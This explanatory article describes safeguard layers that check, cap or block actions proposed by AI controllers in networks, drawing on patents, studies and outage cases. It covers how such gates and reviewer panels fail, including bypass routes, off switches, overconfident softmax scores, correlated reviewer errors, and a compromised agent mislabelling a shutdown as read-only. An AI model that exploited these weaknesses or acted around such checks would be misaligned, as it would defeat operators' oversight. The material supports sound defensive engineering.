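# Safeguards around AI controllers, with an independent view of the system and operator feedback

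## How an AI controller acts, and why engineers put a layer around it

A safeguard around an AI controller is a separate layer between the learned system that makes decisions and the equipment that carries them out. The controller may run a telecommunications network, a power grid, a cooling plant or a vehicle. The safeguard checks each action the controller proposes before any valve, motor or router setting changes. It can allow the action, change it or block it. Some safeguards can also send questions to the operator, the person responsible for running the system, and engineers can use the answers to retrain the AI.

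Aerospace engineers mostly call this arrangement run time assurance, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) do in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. "Safety filter" and "shield" are common names elsewhere.

### One turn of the loop

The first example is an optical network, which carries data as light in glass fibre. Many channels share one fibre, each on its own wavelength. Glass absorbs light, so amplifiers along the route boost the signal. *Generative AI-Driven Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Touch Optical Networks* (2025) describes a network linking six Chinese cities, with stretches of fibre from 47 to 114 km long. The power level is a compromise, because a channel with too little power is lost in the noise that the amplifiers add, while too much power makes the light distort itself and neighbouring channels.

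Control of such a network runs in a loop. The equipment sends out telemetry, a stream of alarms and measurements such as optical power and error rates. The AI controller reads the telemetry and proposes an action, such as raising the gain of one amplifier by 1 dB or moving a channel to another route. The execution layer, which is conventional software, turns the proposal into commands for the actuators, here the amplifiers and optical switches. In networks, this layer is often called the software-defined networking (SDN) controller. The network changes, the telemetry changes with it, and the loop starts again.

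Nishizawa, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Network Digital Twin*, describe the same cycle as observe, estimate, decide, act. The controller has to estimate because nobody can measure everything directly in hundreds of kilometres of mostly inaccessible cable. Its actions can have side effects because channels share equipment. An amplifier setting that corrects one weak channel also changes the power of every other channel in the fibre. A wrong setting can interrupt traffic, which is more serious than the time lost to a wrong diagnosis, so Nishizawa and colleagues want every proposed action checked before it runs.

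Lawson, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Demonstration of Autonomous Class Aware Optimization via Digital Twin Aided Optical Network Agent*, ran a complete loop on a laboratory network of eight switching nodes. They sent two channels through it, a "gold" one with a guaranteed data rate and a "bronze" one that could be slowed under strain. To imitate ageing fibre, they added loss in steps of 0.2 dB, up to 12 dB, and held each step for five to ten minutes. When the gold channel's error rate neared about 80% of the allowance they had set, a group of agents running on a language model proposed slowing the bronze channel to free spectrum for the gold one. A digital twin, which is a software model of the network, checked the proposal, and the execution layer then applied it. In the published log, the system applied the change just under two minutes after detecting the fault.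 In another published record, the language model approved a change with a logged confidence of 50%. The operator received an alert that the channel had changed.

### Where the decisions come from

Many proposed AI controllers for networks use reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement-Learning based routing for packet-optical networks with hybrid telemetry* (2024) defines as learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties. At each step, the controller reads the network's state from telemetry, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

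*DeepRMSA* (2019), an early and widely copied example, defines its state, action and reward very simply. The state describes an incoming connection request and how full the candidate routes are. The action is a choice of one route and one free block of spectrum on it. The reward is +1 if the network serves the request and −1 otherwise.

An AI controller can keep training after it is deployed. *Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control and Proactive Network Operations* (Ong, Côté and colleagues, 2024), a European patent held by the network equipment maker Ciena, describes a system that starts from a large data set and then keeps refining its behaviour on the real network. Sometimes it has to experiment with permitted actions to find the best one, and it does this on the real network rather than on a simulator, where a bad experiment would do no harm.

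The benefit of learning is less clear than the volume of research suggests. Doherty, Matzner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Optical Networks*, found 97 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, rebuilt the exact test problems of five leading ones (DeepRMSA among them), and ran simple fixed rules on the same problems. The best rules matched or beat the published learning results every time, often turning away ten times fewer requests. One strong rule does little more than list 50 candidate routes, sort them by number of hops and take the first free slot. The same study estimates that a network could carry 19 to 36% more traffic at the same rate of refusals, so there is still room for a better method. At least on this task, a safeguard that falls back from the AI to a plain rule may lose little or no performance.

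Operators have been slow to hand control to AI. In a draft on the challenges of AI in network management, the IRTF (Internet Research Task Force) observes that machine learning is not widely used to run real networks, because it replaces mostly deterministic procedures with statistical ones. Even the trials in the six-city network ran the AI agents offline, on data collected from that network.

### Rare errors without a limit

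The main argument for a separate layer is that learned models can be accurate almost all the time and still occasionally make very large errors. Ong and colleagues give an example from optical networking, in which a neural network estimated the optical nonlinear coefficient of each stretch of fibre, a number that describes how strongly the glass distorts intense light. The error stayed below 0.2 dB, a factor of about 1.05, in more than 99.9% of cases. In the rest, the errors were "seemingly unbounded". This network only predicted a property of the fibre, so the figure is not a failure rate for an AI controller. But a controller that sets power levels from such an estimate will act on its errors, however large they are.

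An average can hide a rare but large error. If a model is off by 0.1 dB in 999 cases out of a thousand and by 10 dB, a factor of ten, in the last one, its mean error is only 0.11 dB. Published accuracy figures are often similar summaries. For a live network with 694 amplifiers, Nishizawa and colleagues report that calibration cut the standard deviation of the error in estimated signal quality from about 0.6 dB to 0.24 dB. That is a substantial improvement, but the standard deviation doesn't show how large the worst error was.

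One in a thousand is also not very rare for a machine that runs continuously. A controller that makes one decision a minute makes about 525,000 a year, and if one in a thousand rests on a wild estimate, more than 500 of them are bad. Commercial aviation uses a much stricter threshold. Hobbs and colleagues cite one in a billion flight hours for failures that designers may treat as "extremely improbable".

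The bad cases probably also follow a pattern. Nishizawa and colleagues rate learned amplifier models as potentially very accurate within the range of their training data but uncertain outside it, and they also worry about errors building up along a chain of amplifiers. A network leaves its usual range when something has gone wrong, for example when a cable cut removes half the channels at once, so the estimates may be worst just when the controller has most to do. Ong and colleagues add that an attacker can deliberately feed in false data.

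### Other ways to make the controller safe

Ong and colleagues consider three ways to make the AI itself good enough to connect directly, and object to all of them. They are arguing for their own invention and offer reasoning but no measurements, so their objections need some support from elsewhere.

Changing the reward may not be enough to make a controller safe. Heavy penalties for dangerous actions should steer the policy away from them during training, but Ong and colleagues argue that the policy learns only from outcomes that have already occurred, and that the reward can become less effective as the system discovers new kinds of action. The DeepRMSA reward has a simpler problem. It counts served requests, so losing a hospital's connection lowers it by the same amount as losing a nightly backup. A designer can add a term for hospitals, but must then anticipate the other cases that need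 one.

Several AI systems could vote on each action. This works well when their mistakes are independent. If each of three systems is wrong once in a thousand decisions, a majority is wrong about three times in a million. But systems that learned from the same records share the same gaps, and in the worst case all three fail together, so the error rate is again one in a thousand. Ong and colleagues argue qualitatively that several systems can agree on a harmful action or separately learn bad habits.

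Engineers can also run a small-scale trial, in which the AI controls one part of the network until it has behaved well for long enough. Its behaviour may not carry over to the whole network, and an AI that keeps learning is no longer the system that passed the trial. The trial may also need to be impractically long. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no model of a black-box AI's behaviour to analyse, so statistical testing is the only empirical check. By the usual rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single installation.

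Ong and colleagues leave out the most ambitious alternative, formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the controller meets its specification for every input it could receive. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural network controllers. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report equally severe problems in scaling the method to large models and in specifying what the model is supposed to do. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need a new proof whenever they change the controller.

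This last point is probably the best argument for a wrapper. The check around the controller does not become harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and it remains valid when the controller's software is updated. However, a wrapper covers only the hazards that someone thought to write into it, and its guarantees hold only as far as its model of the equipment does. Ong and colleagues concede that theirs will sometimes stop good actions and leave the network running below its best. Engineers also still need the other methods, because a controller that needs constant overruling is of little use, and Hobbs and colleagues say that a wrapper does not replace confidence in the controller.

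### Where the arrangement comes from

Process plants had separate protection systems long before anyone proposed running them with neural networks. In a chemical plant, one system holds the pressure in a reactor at its target, and another, with its own sensor and valve, shuts off the feed if the pressure rises too high. Engineers keep the two apart so that a single fault cannot disable both.

In the 1990s the Simplex architecture applied the same idea to control software. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simpler and better understood one stands by, and a monitor switches between them when the system nears its limits. The supervised controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in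 less than ten seconds. A ground-collision avoidance system, in service on those jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Ciena filed two US applications, on 8 February and 7 August 2019, and the European patent combines them. The broadest claim covers a module between the AI and the network's execution layer that allows, blocks or modifies each action. Narrower claims add a view of the network independent of the AI, and operator input that is fed back to the learning algorithms. Protection systems had long had their own sensors, and Simplex had long had its switch, so the filings seem to add the combination, applied to networks, with the operator's answers as a source of learning. Trea, a patent database, lists US grants for the safeguard in October 2022 and April 2024, though a patent is not evidence that the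 arrangement it describes works.

*Safety Net Engine for Machine Learning-Based Network Automation* (2022), a US patent application, describes a system that checks a learned routing engine's behaviour against a written policy and adjusts the engine when it breaks the policy. Zheng and colleagues still recommend a Simplex-style layer for machines that contain large language models.

### The path of one action

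Suppose an AI controller proposes turning up an amplifier by 3 dB to strengthen one weak channel. By then the observer, the measuring part of the safeguard, has collected data and estimated the state of the network. Ideally this estimate is independent of the AI controller, with no shared sensors, data path or software, so that one broken power meter cannot cause errors in both.

Every action the AI controller proposes must pass through a gate, which checks it against limits that engineers have set in advance. The engineers first define a safe set, the network states that count as acceptable. For example, they may require that no channel has more errors than its code can repair. The recoverable set is the part of the safe set from which a simpler controller can keep the network acceptable from then on. The trigger is the threshold at which the safeguard takes over from the AI controller.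 If a case is ambiguous or affects a critical service, the gate can hold the action and refer it to the operator.

An action that passes, with or without changes, goes to the execution layer and then to the amplifier. If the safeguard overrules the AI controller, the fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood, takes over. It might leave the amplifier alone and move the weak channel to a spare route. An intervention is any case in which the safeguard or the operator blocks, changes or replaces an action, and a false block is an intervention against an action that would have done no harm. Records of the safeguard's interventions and the operator's decisions can then go back into the AI controller's training.

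## The gate that allows, blocks or changes an action

In Ciena's design, the gate intercepts each proposed action before it reaches the execution layer. The gate applies rules and thresholds that engineers set in advance, rather than searching for the best action, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. It can allow, change or block the action, or ask the operator, for instance when the action has legal implications.

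Ong and colleagues write in their patent that the network is "guaranteed" to avoid conditions its operator considers catastrophic, but they report no test of the gate.

### Checking the diagnosis and the action

An AI controller that repairs a network first diagnoses the problem, then chooses an action. The fuller version of Ciena's design has a checkpoint after each step. The first compares the AI's diagnosis with one from fixed engineering rules, which can use separately collected data, and passes only an accepted diagnosis to the stage that chooses actions. The second checks the chosen action just before it reaches the execution layer.

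The gate needs to check both the AI controller's diagnosis and its proposed action. Suppose one channel is weak because its own transmitter is failing, but the controller concludes that an amplifier has lost gain and proposes adding 3 dB. A check on the action alone could allow this because the command is well within the amplifier's range, but it would double the power of every healthy channel in the fibre. Even if the amplifier really is failing, the proposed remedy may be harmful, such as a restart that disconnects a hospital.

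The network can also change while the AI controller is deciding. Ong and colleagues let the gate use the state that the execution layer reports at the time of the check, which may be newer than the state the AI used. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for AI agents that change cloud infrastructure, goes further and numbers each version of the system's state. An approval is valid only for the version that the reviewers examined, so if another change is made first, the review starts again. To avoid endless repeats, the design numbers versions separately for each part of the infrastructure.

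### Closing the other routes

A gate protects equipment only from commands that pass through it. If the AI controller also has a password to the routers, or can start a maintenance script that has one, it can change the network without any check.

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026) gives the AI no direct access to equipment. The AI returns a structured proposal, a layer of checks examines it, and separate software carries it out. "There is no bypass path", Smith and Palin write. The document is an expired draft by two employees of the networking company Arrcus and is not a standard, but it is unusually specific about what a gate should refuse.

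In He and Yu's design, neither the AI agents that propose changes nor those that review them have write access. They prove that no change can run without a valid approval, assuming that every change passes through the gate and nobody has stolen the signing keys. The proof does not show that the approved changes are safe. They also want an emergency override, with strong authentication and a log, that people can use when the reviewing models are down or there is no time to wait.

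The gate can also have an off switch, such as Ciena's passthrough mode, which disables the gate's effect. This mode is useful while engineers are installing and tuning the gate, but it makes the network's protection depend on who can change one setting. Smith and Palin forbid the AI agent to modify its own limits, even if it suggests an improvement.

### The model's own confidence

The check that needs the least extra computation uses a number the AI already produces. A neural network that sorts events into categories usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns a raw score for each category into a probability. The layer raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If the scores for a fibre cut, a dirty connector and a failing amplifier are 6, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%.

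Ong and colleagues suggest that the gate require the top category to have a high probability, a clear lead over every other category, or both. This catches cases in which the model gives two known explanations similar probabilities, say 48% and 45%. In the eight-node laboratory network, a language model approved a change with a logged confidence of 50%, which even a 60% threshold would have stopped.

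Confidence is much less useful on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so even when a fault was absent from the training data, the network divides the full probability among the causes it was trained on. Many networks also produce larger raw scores as the input moves away from the training data. If the scores above double to 12, 2 and 0, the probability of a fibre cut rises to 99.995%, although there is no new evidence of one. Ong and colleagues list among the risks of AI control unpredictable behaviour on inputs very different from the training data, so this check is weakest in a situation where they particularly want protection.

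He and Yu recompute a model's stated confidence using its record on past cases and the consistency of the evidence. This should help with a model that is habitually overconfident, but a past record is of little use for judging a new kind of fault, and they warn that it goes out of date when a supplier updates the model. Smith and Palin ignore confidence for numerical settings, and their gate rejects any value outside the permitted range.

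### Agreement with a rule-based estimate

Ciena's main check compares the AI's answer with one from engineering rules. The rules are usually less precise than the AI, but engineers can state how far off the rules might be. Ong and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a table.

In one row of the table, the AI measures a quantity as 12 ± 0.1 dB and the rules give 15 ± 4 dB, which allows anything from 11 to 19 dB. The AI's answer lies inside that range, so the gate passes 12 dB. In another row, the AI gives 4 ± 0.1 dB against the same 15 ± 4 dB. The gate discards this answer because it lies almost 7 dB below the lowest permitted value. The gate ignores the AI's stated precision, which is the same in both cases. Categories are treated the same way. If the rules limit an event to type B, C or D, the gate accepts "type B" from the AI and discards "type A".

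The comparison limits the error only loosely, and only if the true value lies within the rules' range. If the AI gives 12 dB and the true value is 19 dB, the answer passes with an error of 7 dB, a factor of five. The midpoint of the rules' range, 15 dB, would have been off by only 4 dB. So in the worst case, the guarded AI is less accurate than the rules alone. The operator accepts this because the AI is more accurate in ordinary cases. A narrower range would tighten the limit but also discard more correct answers.

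The rules can be wrong too. If the true value is 4 dB, perhaps because someone replaced a component without updating the records, the gate discards the correct answer. The gate also doesn't replace the answers it discards. The output in the table is "None", so something else has to determine what the network does next.

All the rows in the table concern measurements or categories of event, which the diagnosis checkpoint handles. Ong and colleagues extend the principle to actions, comparing each one with what they call deterministic decisions, but they don't work through an example. Actions are harder to compare because two different routes for a channel may both be good, so a mismatch between the AI's route and the rules' route doesn't prove that either is harmful. Engineers probably need the rules to produce a set of acceptable actions rather than a single preferred one.

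### Changing an action instead of blocking it

The patent is vaguest about how the gate modifies a result. Ong and colleagues say that the gate can modify a result when it overlaps with the rules' answer. In the row they cite as an example, the AI's result is "type B", the rules allow B, C or D, and the output is still "type B".

One plausible reading is that the gate keeps only the overlap between the AI's range and the range the rules allow. If the AI gives 18 ± 2 dB (16 to 20 dB) and the rules allow 11 to 19 dB, the gate could pass 16 to 19 dB. For an action, the simplest modification is a cap. If the AI controller outputs a gain increase of 3 dB and the limit is 2 dB, the gate sends 2 dB. A cap works well for a single quantity when a smaller step brings part of the benefit with less risk.

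A modified action can be worse than a blocked one if its parts depend on each other. Suppose the AI controller proposes moving link A's traffic to link B and then shutting A down. B has room for only half the traffic, so the gate halves the transfer but still allows the shutdown. The other half of the traffic then has no route. If the gate had blocked the whole plan, every connection would have kept working. Smith and Palin ban autonomous actions in which later steps depend on earlier ones and leave them to people, because the AI agent cannot reliably handle a sequence that fails partway.

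Capping can also turn an impossible value into a valid command. In OSPF, a common routing protocol, each link has a cost and traffic takes the path with the lowest total cost. Smith and Palin allow the agent to set costs from 1 to 65,534. If a faulty AI proposes 70,000, a gate that moves it to the nearest permitted value sends 65,534, and traffic moves off the link wherever another path exists. The cap also hides the sign that something had gone wrong with the AI. Smith and Palin require the gate to reject such values, not adjust them.

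Any change the gate makes to an action creates a new one that the AI controller never proposed. The gate should therefore repeat all the checks on the whole altered action and block it if any part no longer fits.

### Rules that do not depend on the AI

Some actions are unacceptable whatever the diagnosis. Ong and colleagues give the examples of cutting a connection known to be critical and overloading particular equipment. The gate can enforce limits like these without determining what the AI should have done.

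Smith and Palin give a much longer list. The agent may choose only from a fixed catalogue of actions, and only those that the operator has allowed. Each action must have a single target, such as one interface, so a command to reset "all peers" fails automatically. By default the agent may take up to five actions an hour in total and up to three a day on any one target. It must do nothing while routers are recalculating their paths after a disturbance, because another change could make the disturbance worse. It may never touch the interfaces through which engineers manage the equipment, because a mistake there could lock them out, and they might then have to travel to the site to reverse it.

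Fixed rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they miss harm that depends on context. He and Yu tested a conventional rule engine on invented changes to cloud systems. Its rules blocked changes such as opening administrative ports to the public internet or deleting a database without naming a backup. The engine approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes and rejected 2.1% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe changes looked like routine commands. In one of their examples, an AI agent clears disk space by deleting a folder named "active" inside a backup volume. The agent takes the name to mean backups still being made, but the folder holds the only usable copies.

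The rule "Never cut this connection" has the same difficulty. The same command to shut down a link to a hospital is harmless while a second link works but serious when the second link is under repair. To apply the rule properly, the gate has to work out what the network would look like after the command runs.

### Trying the change on a model first

One way to do that is to apply the change to a model of the network, calculate where the traffic would go, and check the result against the fixed rules. In the hospital case, the calculation would show no remaining path and the gate would block the shutdown. The digital twin in the eight-node laboratory network ran this kind of check before the execution layer made the change.

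Sharma (2026) notes in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* that mobile network standards include a function for testing an AI model in emulation before deployment, but no corresponding step for each decision the model makes once it is running.

A model can only predict the effects that it represents. In July 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers removed a policy filter while tidying up the configuration of some routers, according to MobileSyrup (2024). The change flooded the core of the network with routing data, and the core had no overload limit of its own. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. A model that calculated only which destinations were reachable might well have passed the change. To catch the problem, it would also have needed to estimate the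 load on the core routers.

CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* explains why Rogers did not test the change in a laboratory. The change was the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that the company had first rated as high risk. After the earlier phases went smoothly, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to "Low", so staff no longer needed laboratory tests or higher approval. The success of the first five phases was weak evidence that the sixth would be safe, because the sixth did something different. Rogers has since adopted a new risk algorithm and invested in tools to validate router changes, Cartt.ca reports.

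### Matching the check to the risk

Running the most thorough check on every action is impractical, so a gate needs a way to decide how thoroughly to check each one. Sharma, who works at the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes a scoring system called Guard Rail Validation. It scores each proposed action on six dimensions and adds up the weighted scores. In his example, an AI agent proposes switching off an idle mobile cell to save energy, but the cell provides the only emergency coverage in its area.

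| Dimension | Possible scores | Weight | Idle cell | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the network it affects | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action, from reading to shutdown | 0–4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of the service | 1–4 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Autonomy of the AI agent | 0–2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing it | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unusual pattern of recent actions | 0–2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
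| **Total** | | | | **13** |

An action with a score up to 4 runs immediately and leaves a log entry. If the score is from 5 to 8, the gate checks the action against permitted ranges. If it is from 9 to 12, an independent validator, which may be another AI model or a set of rules, must approve the action. At 13 or more, the gate consults three validators and normally needs approval from two, or from all three if the action affects an emergency service. In the example, a validator that looks at load approves the shutdown because the cell is idle. The other two reject it because it would remove emergency coverage, so the gate blocks the shutdown.

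Shutting down the cell scores 13, the minimum for the strictest check. Someone could easily have classed the shutdown as immediately reversible, since the cell can be switched on again, and the total would then have been 12. A single validator would have decided, and if it had been the one that checks load, the cell would have been switched off. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move an action from one level to another, and recommends running the system in logging mode before letting it block anything.

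The labels used to compute the score also need protection. Read-only requests skip the checks, so a compromised agent could try to label a shutdown as a request for data. Sharma's gate looks up the type of action in the network's own records and ignores the agent's description.

Gaps in the configuration weaken the checks. If nobody has defined a permitted range for a setting, the gate treats the range check as passed. If an action scores 9 to 12 and too few sufficiently different validators are available, the gate falls back to the range check. Together, these rules could let a fairly risky action through with no real check. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma requires the gate to refer such actions to an operator when it has no validators, so the design is not entirely consistent. Smith and Palin's gate has a safer default, which is to block the action if it cannot look up a limit or complete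 a check.

Sharma reports no experiments, and the idle cell is only a worked example. He argues that the framework covers known attacks and maps it to the EU's AI Act. For controllers that must act very quickly, he drops the validators and keeps only a local range check, which passes anything outside the ranges to the full system. He acknowledges that this version is less safe.

### Several models reviewing one change

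A small study by He and Yu tested a panel of AI reviewers in cloud computing, not on physical equipment. An AI agent submits a proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and the evidence behind its reasoning. Several language models, none of which can change the system, then review the proposal separately. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist.

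The size of the panel depends on a consequence score. He and Yu take the largest of three quantities: the reach of the change multiplied by the privilege it needs, its irreversibility, and the sensitivity of the data, with adjustable factors on the last two. If this base score is *b* and the uncertainty of the evidence is *u*, the final score is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *ηu*), where *η* sets how much uncertainty counts. With *b* at 0.8, *u* at 0.5 and *η* at 1, the final score is 0.9. Taking the largest quantity has an advantage over adding scores, because irreversibility alone can produce a high score. In Sharma's system, which adds scores, an irreversible configuration change by an autonomous agent to one low-priority element scores only 7.5, which triggers only a range check.

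Panels in the test had two, four or seven members. Each approval counts in proportion to the reviewer's expertise and recalculated confidence, and the total must reach a threshold that rises with the consequence score. Certain specialists can veto a change. The gate also limits how strongly any two members' mistakes may correlate, based on earlier test cases.

Five hundred scenarios were written from templates. Of these, 100 were used to calibrate the system and the rest, except for ambiguous cases, were used to test it. Each scenario was run five times.

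| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model reviewing itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The results for the panel of copies support Ong and colleagues' objection that several AI systems can agree on a harmful action. The panel approved about as many unsafe changes as a single model reviewing itself. In simulations, He and Yu also varied how strongly the panel members' errors were correlated. A simulated panel of copies approved 4.9% of unsafe changes when the copies' errors were independent and 21.0% when they coincided completely. The second figure matches the measured rate, which suggests that the copies were making essentially the same mistakes.

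The mixed panel did far better, approving roughly two unsafe changes in 600 trials. Replacing the reviewers' specialist roles with generic ones raised the rate of unsafe approvals to 14.8%, so the instructions about what to look for seem to matter a lot. In the simulation with fully correlated errors, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. Diversity therefore weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

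The 0.3% result probably would not hold in a real network, because He and Yu designed the system, the scenarios and the labels, and the calibration cases came from the same templates as the test cases. They did not test one independent specialist on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement needs a panel. An attacker could hide instructions in the material that the reviewers read from the proposing agent. The median review took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, which is acceptable for a configuration change but much too slow for decisions about individual packets.

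Ciena's comparison with engineering rules is also a form of voting, but the rules are not learned from data and so cannot share the AI's training errors. A mixed panel of models is better at judging context, such as whether a folder contains the last good backup. A system could reasonably combine the two, with fixed rules able to overrule the panel.

### When the gate itself fails

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and the company's other services were unreachable for about six hours. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess available capacity, but it took down every backbone connection. Facebook had an audit tool that served as a gate to block such commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping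 this one.

Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its sites, could then no longer reach the data centres. In response, they automatically withdrew the announcements that the rest of the internet needed to reach them. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could contact them. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) recounts that the fault also hit the internal tools engineers used in their daily work. Smith and Palin's ban on touching management interfaces addresses this danger.

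The company has not said publicly what the bug was. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman had nothing to add to the original post. This matters for gate design because a rule that blocks every unchecked command would have prevented the outage if the tool crashed or failed to finish its check, but not if it finished and wrongly judged the command safe.

A second, separate barrier could help in either case. Smith and Palin forbid shutting down all of a device's interfaces at once, and recommend enforcing such prohibitions in at least two independent places, for example when the gate validates the action and when software scans the resulting configuration change. The Rogers core had no such backup once the filter was gone. Engineers can also look for bugs in the gate by regularly sending it harmful commands in a test environment, because a gate that wrongly approves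 everything appears to work as long as all the commands are good.

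## Setting the limits that the safeguard enforces

A moving system can be in an acceptable state but no longer able to avoid an unacceptable one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is still acceptable, but it cannot stop in time.

The recoverable set therefore lies inside the safe set, and the trigger lies inside the recoverable set. For the car, the safe set is every position short of the wall, and the recoverable set includes only those that leave enough distance to brake. The trigger is farther still from the wall, because the AI controller may act once more before the safeguard takes over.

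The recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, depends on the fallback as well as on the equipment. For example, a vehicle approaching a fixed wall can stop in time from more combinations of speed and distance if it has better brakes.

### A worked example

Suppose a controller has to keep a load close to its planned level. Let *x* be the deviation from that level, scaled so that the equipment tolerates anything from −1 to 1. Left alone, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step. A control action *u* pushes it up or down:

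*x*(next) = 1.2*x* + *u*

The AI controller may choose any *u* from −0.1 to 0.1. The fallback controller has a stronger actuator and may choose any *u* from −0.15 to 0.15. Positive and negative deviations behave alike, so we need to follow only the positive ones.

The safe set is |*x*| ≤ 1. The recoverable set is smaller, because the deviation grows by 0.2*x* per step and the fallback can subtract at most 0.15. The fallback can therefore hold the deviation only if 0.2*x* ≤ 0.15, which means *x* ≤ 0.75. The table shows what happens from three starting points when the fallback subtracts the full 0.15 at every step.

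| Step | From 0.90 | From 0.75 | From 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.750 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.750 | 0.534 |
| 3 | 1.009 | 0.750 | 0.491 |

A deviation of 0.9 is well within the safe set, but the fallback still fails on its third step. The excess over 0.75 grows by 20% at every step, so any deviation that starts above 0.75 eventually leaves the safe set.

The trigger has to allow for one more action by the AI. The worst action adds 0.1, so the safeguard needs 1.2*x* + 0.1 ≤ 0.75, or approximately *x* ≤ 0.54. At 0.54, the worst action takes the deviation to 0.748, which the fallback can still hold. At 0.6, the same action takes it to 0.82, which is still within the acceptable range but too large for the fallback to hold. The calculation assumes that the fallback acts at the very next step, and any delay requires a lower trigger.

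A trigger of 0.54 leaves the AI controller only about half of the safe range, and some of this caution is unnecessary. If the deviation is 0.6 and the AI proposes −0.1, the next value is 0.62, which is harmless. A safeguard that checks only the state would still take over, causing a false block. A gate that also checks the proposed action can avoid this by allowing any action *u* for which |1.2*x* + *u*| ≤ 0.75. At a deviation of 0.6, it would allow actions up to +0.03. Above about 0.71, none of the AI's actions would pass.

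A stronger fallback also gives the AI more freedom. If the fallback could use 0.2 instead of 0.15, the whole safe set would be recoverable and the trigger could move out to 0.75.

Model error has the opposite effect. If the deviation actually grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, the recoverable set shrinks to 0.6 and the trigger should be 0.4. If the engineers keep the trigger at 0.54, which was correct for 20% growth, the AI can push the deviation to 0.775, and the fallback fails four steps later.

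### Simplex switching

The monitor in a Simplex architecture uses this reasoning to decide when to switch controllers. The AI controller keeps control as long as the fallback could still recover the system after the AI's next action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over until the system is back at a comfortable distance from the limit.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA set out what engineers have to prove. The system must start in a safe state. While the AI is in control, the state must stay safe between checks, and whenever the trigger fires, the fallback must be able to take over from that state. The fallback must then keep the system safe from every such state. The researchers verified the general argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

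None of this requires them to know how the AI works. In one of their examples, an AI flies a drone behind another drone, and the proof assumes only that both drones' speeds stay between known limits. The fallback brakes the follower to its minimum speed if the gap becomes too small. While working on the proof, they found that the time between checks must also be limited to the time the follower needs to brake from its top speed to its lowest.

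Most of the work in Simplex comes before operation, because someone has to find a fallback that engineers can analyse and then calculate its recoverable set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this for a small delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The fallback was a standard path-following controller. Calculating the recoverable set for one group of settings took about 100 minutes on a laptop. Once the robot was driving, a check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

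Their experiments show how much the safeguard depends on its model of the robot. They first ran a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, and made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The safeguard looked one control period ahead, and in 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. With the same one-period check, the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m, depending on the fallback and the curve.

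The equations had left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues compensated by having the safeguard look further ahead. It predicted where the robot would be after several periods of the proposed action, and switched unless a fallback could recover from there. With a prediction of ten periods, or half a second, one configuration still broke the one-metre limit. With 15 periods, the largest deviation in any configuration was 0.68 m.

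The longer look-ahead makes the safeguard more cautious, since the fallback takes over while the robot still has room to spare. This margin was chosen by experiment, so the original proof does not cover it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including the missing effects in the proof, so that the margin could be calculated instead of tuned.

They also tried to reduce unnecessary switches by giving the robot two fallbacks, one slower and able to recover from more states, the other faster. The AI could stay in control if either fallback could recover the robot. In the matched simulation, this let the robot stray an average of 0.44 m before the safeguard stepped in, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 m with a single fallback. But this was also the configuration that broke the limit on the real robot at ten periods. The extra freedom came partly from relying more on the model.

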